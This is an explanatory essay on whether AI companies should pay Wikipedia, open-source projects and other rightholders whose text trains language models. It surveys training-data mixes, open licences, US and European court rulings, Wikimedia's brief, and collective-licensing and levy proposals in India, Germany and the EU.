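# Sharing the benefits of frontier AI with the digital commons it was trained on

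## The digital commons and its place in AI training

The digital commons is the online information that anyone may use, together with the communities and institutions that produce and maintain it. It includes Wikipedia, open-source software, public question-and-answer sites, open-access research papers and digitised books whose copyright has expired. Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on enormous amounts of text from the open web. Some of the most carefully edited text there comes from the commons. Lawyers, economists and the people who run open projects disagree about whether those companies owe anything in return.

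Suppose one volunteer writes an encyclopedia article about a river system and another maintains a small code library that converts dates between formats. An AI company trains a model on both, along with trillions of other words, and sells subscriptions to it. Both volunteers published under licences that let anyone reuse their work, so it is not obvious that the company did anything wrong. Still, the sales send no money to the volunteers or to the organisations that keep their work online. Huang and Siddarth (2023) argued in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that much of the value of such models comes from the commons, while the companies may capture most of the profit. They left open whether that creates a duty to pay.

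### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if an owner can keep people out at reasonable cost. An ocean fishery is rival, because a cod caught by one boat is gone for the others, and it is very hard to keep boats out. Goods that are rival but hard to exclude people from are called common-pool resources, and they are at risk of overuse. In a fishery, each boat keeps all of its extra catch, while the whole fleet bears the loss of stock.

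Like a fishery, an encyclopedia article on an open website is hard to fence off, but it is not rival. A million people can read it, or a thousand training runs can use it, without depleting it, so it has no need for the kind of catch limits that make sense for cod. The standard worry about such goods, called public goods, is that too few people will bear the cost of making them, since everyone can enjoy them without paying.

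Excludability is partly a choice, because a publisher can put a journal article behind a paywall and an open site could do the same. Enclosure means turning a resource that was open to all into one that an owner controls, and both supporters and opponents of payment say they want to avoid it.

Huang and Siddarth define commons as resources that are rival and hard to keep people out of, yet elsewhere in the same paper they call digital goods non-rivalrous. Each description is partly right, because the text is not rival but the resources that keep it available are. A server can answer only so many requests at once, somebody pays for the bandwidth, and an editor who spends an evening removing spam cannot spend it writing. In April 2025, after automated programs that fetch web pages (crawlers) had strained its servers, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, wrote that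 the content is free "but our infrastructure is not". *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) quotes that line and builds its definition around the same distinction, counting the museums, archives, researchers and volunteers who look after the collections as part of the commons.

So AI developers cannot use up an article, but they could in principle wear down the means of keeping it accurate and online.

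### What the training data contains

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at over 300 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media. Its most frequent domains include wikipedia.org, blogspot.com and ebay.com. Developers then add smaller collections that they consider more valuable, such as public code, research papers, books and encyclopedias.

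Very few developers publish the proportions of the sources in their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does, and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the exact recipe for its models, measured in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads as units. The mix has 5.93 trillion tokens. For comparison, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected only public-domain and openly licensed text, from 30 sources, for the dataset described in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They then trained two models, named Comma, on a filtered and reweighted version of it.

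| Material | Share of tokens, *Olmo 3* | Share of tokens, Comma (Kandpal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages from Common Crawl | 76.1% | 8.7% (openly licensed pages only) |
| Research papers and academic documents | 14.5% | 34.4% |
| Public code | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% | no separate entry |
| Question-and-answer sites (Stack Exchange) | no separate entry | 13.5% |
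| Wikipedia and its sister projects | 0.04% | 8.6% |
| Public-domain books | no separate entry | 2.1% |
| Patents, court and government records, transcripts and other | no separate entry | 19.7% |

The Olmo proportions look typical. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a smaller, newer open mix of about 450 billion tokens, also reports that roughly 80 percent of it is web data.

Wikipedia may matter more to training than its very low figure suggests. Some of its text is very likely in the Common Crawl portion too, and developers can show a model the same text several times. The Comma mix, for example, repeats the Wikimedia material six times. According to *MegaWika 2* (2025), some training runs also save Wikipedia for a final stage in which the model's parameters change only slightly. The Olmo mix is a counterexample to the claim in *Small edits, large models* (2026) that every known training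 mix gives Wikipedia extra weight. Wikipedia makes up 0.04 percent of both the pool Olmo's developers collected and the mix they used, whereas they roughly tripled the amount of code.

A source's token count is a poor guide to its worth. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each source separately and found that the amount of text in a source had little to do with its quality. This result counts against dividing money among sources by volume.

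The table also shows that how much training data counts as part of the commons depends heavily on the definition. Most of the web is under ordinary copyright, and only a small fraction has an open licence. On a strict definition, the largest part of a typical training mix (blogs, shops, news sites) is public but not part of the commons. Huang and Siddarth use a wider definition that includes Reddit threads and reporting in *The Guardian*. Noroozian and colleagues include only public-domain and openly licensed material, and claim that today's generative models would not exist without it. The Comma models, trained only on open text, partly support that claim. With 7 billion parameters each, they roughly matched Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, but those Llama models date from 2023 and are far behind the current frontier.

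Little public information exists about what frontier models are trained on. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that the duty began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later, and that models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In January 2026 they found five summaries, none from a major developer. By August the AI Accountability Lab had found 39, as it reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), but no developer had said which specific websites it crawls.

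OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers its current flagship, is representative of such filings. It names Common Crawl, reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text (the top band in the official template), and describes the sites OpenAI crawled by type, such as academic repositories and community sites. It does not name those sites or give each source's share. OpenAI also states there that it does not enter partnerships solely to get publicly available data, so in practice a project whose whole output is already public has little to sell.

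*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about disclosure and found that training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from a harder test, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025, but several companies also stopped publishing information they had previously published.

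### Contributors, stewards and rightholders

Proposals to "pay the commons" tend to treat people and organisations with different claims as one group. A contributor adds to the commons, as a Wikipedia editor does. A steward hosts or maintains part of it, as the Wikimedia Foundation does for Wikipedia. A rightholder owns the copyright in a work, as a publisher does when an author has signed it over.

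The contributor, rightholder and steward of a text can all be different. A biologist writes a paper and transfers the copyright to a learned society, which publishes it under an open licence. PubMed Central, the archive of the US National Library of Medicine, hosts a free copy. The biologist is the contributor, the society is the rightholder and the library is the steward. A payment for the paper could reasonably go to any of them, and would reward something different in each case.

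Wikipedia's editors keep the copyright in what they write, so the Wikimedia Foundation owns almost none of the text it hosts. A single article may have hundreds of rightholders, many known only by a username. A novel from 1890 has no rightholder left, though a library may have spent a lot of money scanning it. The commons has no single owner who could receive payment, which Noroozian and colleagues see as the main complication in paying anyone back.

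### Training and retrieval

AI companies use this material in two ways. The first is training. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that came next in the text more likely. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this gives the model its command of language and much of its factual knowledge. The finished model does not hold a library of the texts, but it can sometimes reproduce passages word for word.

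Retrieval happens after a model has been trained. When a user asks a question, the product searches the web or a stored collection and copies the relevant pages into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, often with a link. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) notes that work on retrieval relies heavily on Wikipedia for its source texts.

Payment is easier to tie to retrieval than to training. A website can count how often a company fetches a page and could charge for each fetch, and a reader can see which page an answer came from. Tracing a model's output back to the training texts that shaped it is still a research problem, as Kandpal and colleagues point out. Retrieval also makes companies depend on the upkeep of the commons as well as on its existing text. The Olmo mix's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023 and the mix's newest web pages from December 2024,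 so a product built on that model would need fresh pages to answer a question about last week.

### What open licences and copyright law require

An open licence gives everyone permission in advance to use a work under certain conditions. Wikipedia uses CC BY-SA, one of the licences written by the non-profit Creative Commons. Anyone may copy and adapt the text without payment, even commercially, provided they credit the source, link to the licence and mark their changes. Anyone who publishes an adaptation must put it under the same terms. The GNU General Public License (GPL), common in open-source software, also requires no payment. It lets anyone run and modify a program, but whoever distributes the program must offer its source code under the GPL too. People who only run the program privately don't have to share its source code.

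How those conditions apply to a trained model is unsettled. They bind only where copyright law would otherwise require permission, so if training needs no permission, a developer can train on a CC BY-SA article without meeting the licence's terms. Noroozian and colleagues note that Creative Commons designed its licences to spread material and that they do not record preferences about how it is used. An author cannot use one to allow reading but refuse AI training. The non-commercial variants come closest to expressing such a preference, so Kandpal and colleagues left them out of a collection meant to be open. Dataset labels can also mislead, because the open licence on a large web collection such as Dolma covers the compilation, while each page remains under whatever terms its author chose.

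Whether training needs permission depends on the country. In the United States, fair use allows some copying without permission, and a court decides each case by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Courts have begun to apply that test to AI training and have not all reached the same conclusion.

A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rightholders can opt out by reserving their rights, which they must do in a machine-readable form for online material.

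The usual opt-out signal is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should leave alone. OpenAI says its training crawler respects the file. But the site's operator controls it, so a Wikipedia editor who objects to training cannot opt out alone, and an operator who opts out does so for every contributor.

### Ways to pay, and the four positions

A fund is a pool of money that some body distributes for a stated purpose. Contributions may be voluntary or compulsory. Huang and Siddarth, for instance, proposed that a consortium finance organisations that monitor and audit AI models. A levy is a compulsory charge on a product or service, collected for a stated purpose. Many European countries charge one on blank discs and copying devices to compensate authors for private copying. The proceeds of a levy can go into a fund. In collective licensing, one organisation licenses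 the works of many rightholders together and divides the fees among them, as music collecting societies do for radio stations. Of the three, collective licensing depends most on whether the law lets companies copy works for free, because a company that may do so has no reason to buy a licence.

Defenders of free use hold that learning from published material has never required payment, and that charging for training would damage the openness that makes the commons valuable. Many authors and publishers reply that copying whole works to build a commercial product should require permission and a fee paid to the rights holder. Supporters of a levy would charge AI companies and spend the money on the shared institutions that keep the commons running, without trying to work out how much each work contributed. Others would pay people directly, either individuals for the data they supplied or every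 member of the public through an equal dividend, arguing that the models draw on nearly everyone's work.

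## The case for free use without payment

Defenders of free use think AI companies owe nothing for training on published text, whether or not it has an open licence. This view also has support outside the AI industry. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, the groups backing the company include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation; the American Library Association; and Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

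### Copying, learning and the public benefit

The first argument for free use is that text is non-rival. Training a model on it takes nothing away from other readers or developers, so charging for that use just discourages some people from it.

The usual reply is that copying doesn't use up the text, but people could stop writing it. The copyright blog post *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (Copyhype, 2026) argues, using Wikipedia as its example, that counting only the gains from AI leaves out what society loses if its sources of information weaken. The fact that copying doesn't use up the text is therefore a good reason not to charge for copies, but a much weaker reason not to charge for upkeep. How much AI use adds to the cost of upkeep is an empirical question.

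Defenders also say that training is closer to reading than to republishing. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts, so someone who reads ten articles about rivers and then writes an eleventh owes the ten authors nothing. Training uses copies of the text to adjust the model's parameters, and users never see those copies. In support, OpenAI cites its expert's finding of 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one chat in 800,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which covers a filing of 23 October. The count comes from one party's expert and misses close paraphrases, but it suggests that wholesale copying is rare in ordinary use.

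Another argument for free use is that it benefits the public. American copyright law exists to promote progress, and three technology trade associations put that purpose first in their *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), filed in a separate suit over the Mosaic language models. People get free or cheap chatbots, and open models that they can download and adapt. If every text needed a licence, there would probably be fewer of both. This argument seems right, but it does little to show how the gains should be divided, since a Wikipedia editor who uses a free chatbot benefits in the same way as someone who never edited anything.

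### The competition argument

The argument about competition starts with when developers incur costs. A developer needs roughly the same breadth of text whether its model will have a thousand users or a billion, because most training happens before the first user arrives. If it had to license that text, the cost would depend on the size of the collection, not on sales.

Suppose each AI developer had to pay $200 million for its training data. A company with 500 million users would pay 40 cents per user. A startup with 100,000 users would pay $2,000 per user, and a university lab that gives its model away would have no sales to cover the cost. The large company could absorb the cost, while the startup would give up or build on a model rented from the large company. With fewer rivals, the large company could raise its prices and recover some of what it paid.

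Licensing fees can keep out smaller firms even when no law requires them. *ASCAP for AI*, a blog essay, quotes the investor Hunter Walk, who thinks the payments big firms already make for training data create "a huge barrier to entry for challengers". The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightholders, used such deals to argue against fair use, telling the New York court that a robust market for training licences already exists and that harm to it counts against the defence. The law professor Matthew Sag disputes this in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), arguing that companies sign these deals to get access or avoid lawsuits, and that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet. He is probably right about scale, since no licensing department will ever contact most owners of the pages in Common Crawl. If AI companies had to negotiate licences, in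 practice they would make deals with large publishers, and volunteers would get almost none of the money.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* similarly warns that a hasty ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, while the problems of consent and distribution remain unsolved.

Supporters of payment have a good answer, which is to charge a share of revenue instead of a fixed fee. At 1 percent, a firm with $20 billion in sales pays $200 million and one with $1 million pays $10,000. *ASCAP for AI* develops a version of this that builds on Walk's proposal to exempt startups and researchers who have not released a model or who handle fewer than, say, 100,000 queries a day. It adds limits on revenue and registered users. Above those limits, developers would pay a collecting society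 on a scale that rises with queries and revenue. Non-profits and accredited institutions would pay nothing for research.

A revenue charge with size thresholds answers most of the competition argument. But it helps a small developer only if rightholders can't also refuse permission, so it needs a law that replaces the right to refuse with a right to be paid. Proving which works went into a model is also a fixed cost, which developers would have to pay whatever their size. The thresholds would need regular revision. A software agent can send hundreds of requests during one programming task, so a fairly small business may now reach 100,000 queries a day. A developer that gives its model away earns no revenue to charge, even if other companies profit from hosting it, which is why most levy proposals need a special rule for open models.

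The competition argument is strong against individually negotiated licences but weak against a proportional charge with exemptions. Advocates often present it as equally strong against both.

### What American courts have decided

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use, as was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of books from pirate sites was not. Anthropic later settled with the authors over the pirated copies, so an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's reasoning about training.

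In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He still thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works, a harm lawyers call market dilution.

The two judges disagreed openly about the comparison with human learning. Alsup wrote that the authors might as well complain about schools teaching children to write well, since that also produces competing books. Chhabria found the analogy a poor one, because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing works in almost no time. Both points seem fair to me as far as they go, but Alsup was describing training, while Chhabria was describing its effect on the market.

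EFF and other defenders of free use reject the market dilution theory. A cookery writer whose book teaches thousands of people to write recipes can't sue them for competing, and these defenders think authors likewise shouldn't be able to sue over a model's output unless it copies their work. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*, EFF and Chamber of Progress (2026) told the judge in the Mosaic suit that copyright exists to stop infringement, not creative competition. Even if courts accepted the theory, it would do little for the commons, since Wikipedia has no sales to lose and its editors have already given up the licence fees.

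In July 2026 Judge Chhabria refused to let the *Kadrey* plaintiffs appeal early over Meta's downloading from pirate sites, so the federal appeals court for California won't rule on that issue for now (Copyhype, 2026).

The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling more than a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft together, including those of the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. Sag (2026), in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, expects it to be the first ruling anywhere on news publishers' claims. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide without a trial. The Trump administration filed a brief supporting OpenAI the same month, but the brief is only advisory (Insurance Journal, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*, 2026). Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement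 Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*, counted 52 outside briefs by the 30 October deadline, of which 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported the defendants and eight were neutral. The two sides finished their written arguments in November, and the next step is a hearing, which the court has not yet scheduled (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026).

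Even if Judge Stein rules entirely for OpenAI, Congress could still tax AI revenue to fund libraries or open-source projects, because fair use determines only whether copying infringes copyright.

### Wikimedia's middle position

On 29 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation asked Stein to accept a brief in support of neither party. According to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026), the brief argued that training was likely fair use but retrieval that copies web pages and reproduces them in answers likely was not. It also argued that scraping, or merely downloading a page, should not count as a "use" under copyright law. Stein allowed the brief on 6 November, along with 55 others.

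Under this approach, a developer could train on Wikipedia for free, but a chatbot that fetched an article and reproduced its text would have to credit the source and keep the adapted text under the same licence.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts one of the most heavily copied sites on the web, wants training to stay free, partly because Wikipedia itself depends on limits to copyright. Its volunteers read copyrighted books and newspapers and restate what they find. In October 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss claims that ChatGPT's outputs, including summaries of novels, infringed copyright. Sag warned in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)* that this reasoning threatened thousands of Wikipedia articles. The Foundation also uses language models, for example to find illegally posted personal information and to help editors.

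Retrieval is different because the licence matters most to Wikimedia there. A ruling that retrieval is fair use would make attribution optional at the moment a reader sees the text. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) quotes the Foundation's lawyers warning against treating fair use as "a green light to snub licensing terms".

Money may also be a factor in the Wikimedia Foundation's position. Wright reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity have agreed to pay for Wikipedia content, even though anyone may copy it for free. They are presumably buying reliable, high-volume access, which the Foundation can sell without any copyright claim over training. It would gain little from such a claim because the editors own the text. Its brief is advocacy by the organization that runs Wikipedia, and some editors might want a stricter rule.

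The brief's argument also depends on a clearer distinction between training and retrieval than exists. A model that has learned an article well can give readers the same facts from its parameters, without fetching the article or linking to it. Restricting only retrieval could encourage developers to rely more on what their models have learned, at least for facts that don't change.

### European courts

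EU law arguably gives developers a firmer legal basis for training, because its text-and-data-mining exception covers commercial uses too. The EU Court of Justice's first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian operator of news portals claims that Google's Gemini chatbot used its articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, published his non-binding opinion on the case on 3 November 2026.

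Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He still gave provisional answers, concluding that training does involve copying protected works, but that the exception covers this copying and it does not unreasonably harm rightholders. As Rijo (2026) summarises in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, retrieval can infringe if the company scrapes past a paywall or if the answer follows an article's wording so closely that readers can skip the original, but facts remain free to use. This is close to the distinction Wikimedia draws, though it was reached under different law.

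In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel is sceptical of the opinion's economics and counts 34 premises about the market in it, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found to be true. A right to refuse is worth little to a publisher that can't afford to use it. The right at issue also covers only press publications, so Wikipedia's editors would have to rely on ordinary copyright. The Court has not yet ruled.

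German judges have been less friendly to developers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music collecting society, over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court accepted that preparing and analysing text counts as data mining, but held that lyrics memorised in the model's parameters are copies that the data-mining exception does not cover (Förster, 2026). OpenAI appealed that December, and *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the appeal as pending. In a 2026 case against the music generator Suno, the same court found that the copies made for training also infringed copyright, even under American fair-use tests, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno had bypassed download restrictions on YouTube, which weakened its defence.

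The Munich reasoning is compatible with OpenAI's count of 24 verbatim outputs, since a model can memorise a passage that users rarely ask for. If the reasoning survives appeal, it could matter a lot for open licences. Under it, a model that had memorised Wikipedia articles would contain copies of them, and its developer might have to meet the licence's attribution terms for the model itself. Developers often train models on Wikipedia text several times, which makes memorisation more likely.

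### Did contributors agree to this?

For openly licensed text, defenders of free use argue that contributors have already consented, since volunteers freely accepted CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use.

Someone who wrote a Wikipedia article in 2012 almost certainly wasn't thinking of chatbots. That alone doesn't undo the permission, because open licences are meant to allow uses the author can't foresee. Machine learning on large collections of text was also already known. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* traces the practice to university researchers, so a well-informed editor might have expected some research use. A paid product that answers readers' questions in place of the article was much harder to picture before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. According to *Commons Captured* (2026), GPT-3 drew 3 percent of its training data from Wikipedia.

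The bigger problem is that the permission came with conditions, which a developer has to meet if it relies on the licence. If it relies on fair use instead, it doesn't have to meet them, but it can't easily cite the contributors' consent to justify the use. *Commons Captured* also points out that the licence has no mechanism for enforcing its terms against AI systems.

Consent is also a poor defence for using most of the training data, because most web pages carry no open licence. For those pages, defenders have to argue that publishing on the open web implies permission. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the news publishers suing OpenAI deny that any such implied licence exists. Bloggers who have never heard of robots.txt can hardly be said to consent by leaving it unchanged.

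Even a valid licence settles only part of what is fair. Volunteers who chose CC BY-SA gave up payment for the text but not credit, so a demand for back pay on their behalf looks weak, while a complaint about missing attribution is much stronger. The licence also does not cover use of the steward's servers. A company that sends millions of automated requests uses bandwidth that the steward pays for and that contributors had no power to give away. Charging for that bandwidth is consistent with the case for free use, and Wikimedia already does so.

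## The case for paying authors and other rightholders

Wikimedia charges AI companies for using its servers, while authors and publishers want them to pay for using the works themselves. GEMA (2026), the German music collecting society, summarized their argument for the German parliament's culture committee in February 2026. It said that human creativity is the basis of all generative AI, that developers have mostly trained on authors' works without consent or payment, and that the output increasingly competes directly with what people make.

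The claim about value holds for works taken together but is hard to show for any single work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's expert estimated that one book changed the model's performance by less than 0.06 percent, which is no different from noise. The model would presumably be much worse without any books, since Meta chose to download so many. Supporters of collective payment conclude that authors have to bargain as a group, because almost no individual author has anything a developer needs.

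Complaints about the use of work without permission are as old as copyright. IRIS's *Copyright and AI training* cites the Statute of Anne, the British act of 1710, in which Parliament condemned printers who published books without the owners' consent, a practice that it said cost those owners dearly and often left whole families ruined. The parallel is loose, since those printers sold whole copies and a chatbot rarely reproduces a book. The act protected "authors or proprietors", who were often different people then, as they are now.

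Newer proposals rely mainly on the argument that AI output competes with human work, partly because that competition matters whatever courts decide about training. Josef Drexl, of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, argues instead from the AI industry's own interest. In slides for a talk in November 2025, Drexl (2025) described AI output as a mere empirical approximation that cannot replace human work, so anyone who wants better AI must also support human creators. This is compatible with the complaint about competition, because a film producer can save money with generated background music even if the next generation of music models will need new human recordings. Each producer's choice makes sense, but composers earn less as a result.

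### Three ways to collect the money

Proposals to pay rightholders mostly use one of three legal mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who may refuse | Who distributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Developers that sign | The contract | The developer, and authors who don't join | The society, to its members |
| Extended collective licence | Developers that sign | The contract, which the law extends to non-members' works | The developer, and any author who opts out | The society, to members and to non-members who claim |
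| Statutory remuneration right | Every company the law covers | Whatever use the law names, such as training or output | Nobody, unless the law adds an opt-out | A designated society, to rightholders it can identify |

Under a voluntary collective licence, authors give a society the right to license their works. The society publishes a price, a developer signs, reports its income and pays, and the society deducts its costs and divides the rest among its members. GEMA published such an offer in September 2024, asking music generators for 30 percent of their net income. A developer that believes it needs no licence can ignore the offer, and then the society has to sue.

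The society also needs agreements from its members that cover AI use. The Munich judgment against the music generator Suno, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), describes additional agreements in which composers and music publishers gave GEMA the exclusive right to license AI uses, including training, fine-tuning and output. One composer had no such agreement. Two co-authors, Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd, authorised GEMA in agreements dated February and March 2026, when the case was already under way. If one of Europe's best-organised societies had to fill such gaps during a lawsuit, a society for bloggers or programmers would start with far fewer agreements in place.

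Extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries have used since the 1960s, applies a collecting society's licences to authors who never joined it. If a society that represents most Danish poets signs a contract with an AI developer, the law lets the developer use poems by non-members on the same terms. The society must treat those poets as it treats its members, publicise the licence and let anyone withdraw easily. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows member states to set up such schemes where asking each rightholder for permission would be impractical, as it is for AI training. But a licence under Article 12 covers use only within the country that authorises it, so it poorly suits a model trained in Texas and sold across Europe.

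Authors don't necessarily welcome extended licences either. In November 2024 Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree on extended licences for AI training, then withdrew it two months later after many creators objected. The ministry thought the decree would give non-members of collecting societies a payment they couldn't otherwise get, but many authors thought it would license their work by default unless they noticed and objected.

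Under a statutory remuneration right, the law allows the use, removes or limits the rightholder's power to forbid it, and requires the company to pay. Private-copying levies already work this way, and nobody has to prove that the buyer of a phone copied a particular song. Because neither side can refuse, this right is the best answer to the competition argument against licensing. It is also the option most open to legal challenge. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets countries limit the reproduction right only in special cases that don't conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author. Whether a compulsory licence for all commercial AI training would pass that test is disputed.

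### India's plan to charge for training

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper that proposed a law under which developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and rightholders could not refuse. Developers would owe nothing until they earned money from a model, and would then pay a percentage of revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A central non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to rightholders through their societies. Rightholders who belonged to no society could claim a share by registering their works.

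Nasscom, India's technology industry association, had a seat on the committee and dissented. It preferred an exception for text and data mining that rightholders could opt out of, which is roughly the European arrangement. The working paper is a consultation document, and India would have to amend its Copyright Act to adopt its proposal.

The revenue link protects startups and researchers, and the single collecting body spares developers thousands of negotiations. Both features depend on taking away authors' right to refuse, which is why the plan has opponents among creators as well as in the technology industry. The fixed percentage of revenue determines only how much a developer owes, so the collecting body must decide how to divide the money between, for example, a Hindi novelist and a Tamil newspaper.

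### Germany's plan to charge for output

Germany's government wants to charge for what AI systems produce, according to its reply to a European Commission consultation on copyright. The news agency dpa reported on the reply on 27 November 2026. The government had not published it by the following day, so the details here come from dpa's report, as described in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026).

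Providers of generative AI services would pay when their systems generate text, music or video that competes with human work. Payment would then follow one of two tracks, depending on what the rightholder chooses:

- Rightholders who leave their works available for training without charge would share in the payments, which collecting societies would distribute.
- Rightholders who object to training would get nothing from that pool and would negotiate their own licences with AI companies.

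Germany also wants opting out to be easier and verifiable. Any company offering a model in the EU would have to show that it complied with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model.

The reasons for charging at the output stage are mainly practical. A rightholder who sues over training has to prove that a particular work was in the data, and usually can do so only if the work is recognisable in the output. Training may also fall under foreign law. The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States, but EU law governs content generated in the EU. In a speech on 9 November the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, therefore proposed tying payment to generation, whether or not a work is recognisable in the result.

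Copyright scholars and collecting societies had already proposed similar charges. Martin Senftleben, a copyright professor at the University of Amsterdam, has argued since 2022 for a lump-sum levy on AI systems whose literary and artistic output can replace human work. He thinks a charge on training would burden companies that train in Europe and encourage others to train elsewhere, while a charge on output would reach everyone who sells in Europe. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben, 2026) weighs the current trend towards individual licences against the advantages of collective payment and looks at ways to combine them. Drexl also favours a payment on output that doesn't depend on proof of copying. Robert Staats, managing director of VG Wort, the German collecting society for writers and publishers, sketched a similar right in November 2025, stressing that this was his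 personal view. His slides, *KI Regelungsansätze* (Staats, 2025), start from the premise that generative AI is inconceivable without protected works at both the input and the output stage.

As Cornelißen points out, collecting societies have a financial interest in this plan. They would administer a new and possibly large stream of money and deduct their costs from it. This is a reason to look for support from people who wouldn't be handling the money, though it isn't an argument against the plan.

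The harder problem is justifying the payment. If companies owe it because their products compete with human work, it isn't clear why only copyright holders should receive it, and not a call-centre worker who loses a job to a chatbot. The best answer is that output payments work like the levy on blank discs. Developers train on nearly everything they can reach, so the law may presume that an author's published work was used, without requiring proof. The payment is then still for copying, and is charged on output because that is convenient.

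Germany's two tracks are partly consistent with that answer, since only people who make their works available for training are paid. But a novelist who opts out faces the same competition from generated novels and gets nothing from the pool. Opting out is more attractive for a large publisher that can negotiate its own deal than for a poet who can't. Cornelißen thinks the government deliberately made the collective track attractive to small rightholders who will never negotiate with an AI company. Many German authors' organisations want a different default. Their federation, the Initiative Urheberrecht, asked parliament in *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026) for an opt-in, under which an author who did nothing would be left out of training.

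Nobody has defined competing content. Advertising copy probably counts, but program code might not. Users may bear the cost through higher prices. The German government warned that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or less available.

### Where EU legislation stands

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI, with 460 votes in favour. According to extracts in the Council of the EU's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026), members found evidence of widespread copyright violations by AI companies, including use of pirated sources and disregard for opt-outs. They called current law insufficient and asked for an additional framework, with a working licensing market to restore rightholders' bargaining power. They also wanted a European register of every copyrighted work used in training and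 of the artists who had opted out, as Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026) reported.

The resolution is not binding, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind. Its remedy also differs from Germany's. A licensing market depends on the right to refuse, and that right is most useful to rightholders with something scarce to sell. The register looks unrealistic for web text because almost every page in Common Crawl is a copyrighted work. A complete register would list billions of entries, most with no known owner.

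Pressure from governments has grown this year. In May, eight EU governments (Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain) asked the other member states to discuss a thorough review of copyright law. At the ministers' debate on 12 May, Spain's culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, asked for clarity on the scope of the data-mining exception and the conditions for training, and more transparency about models. The states that spoke supported the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration*.

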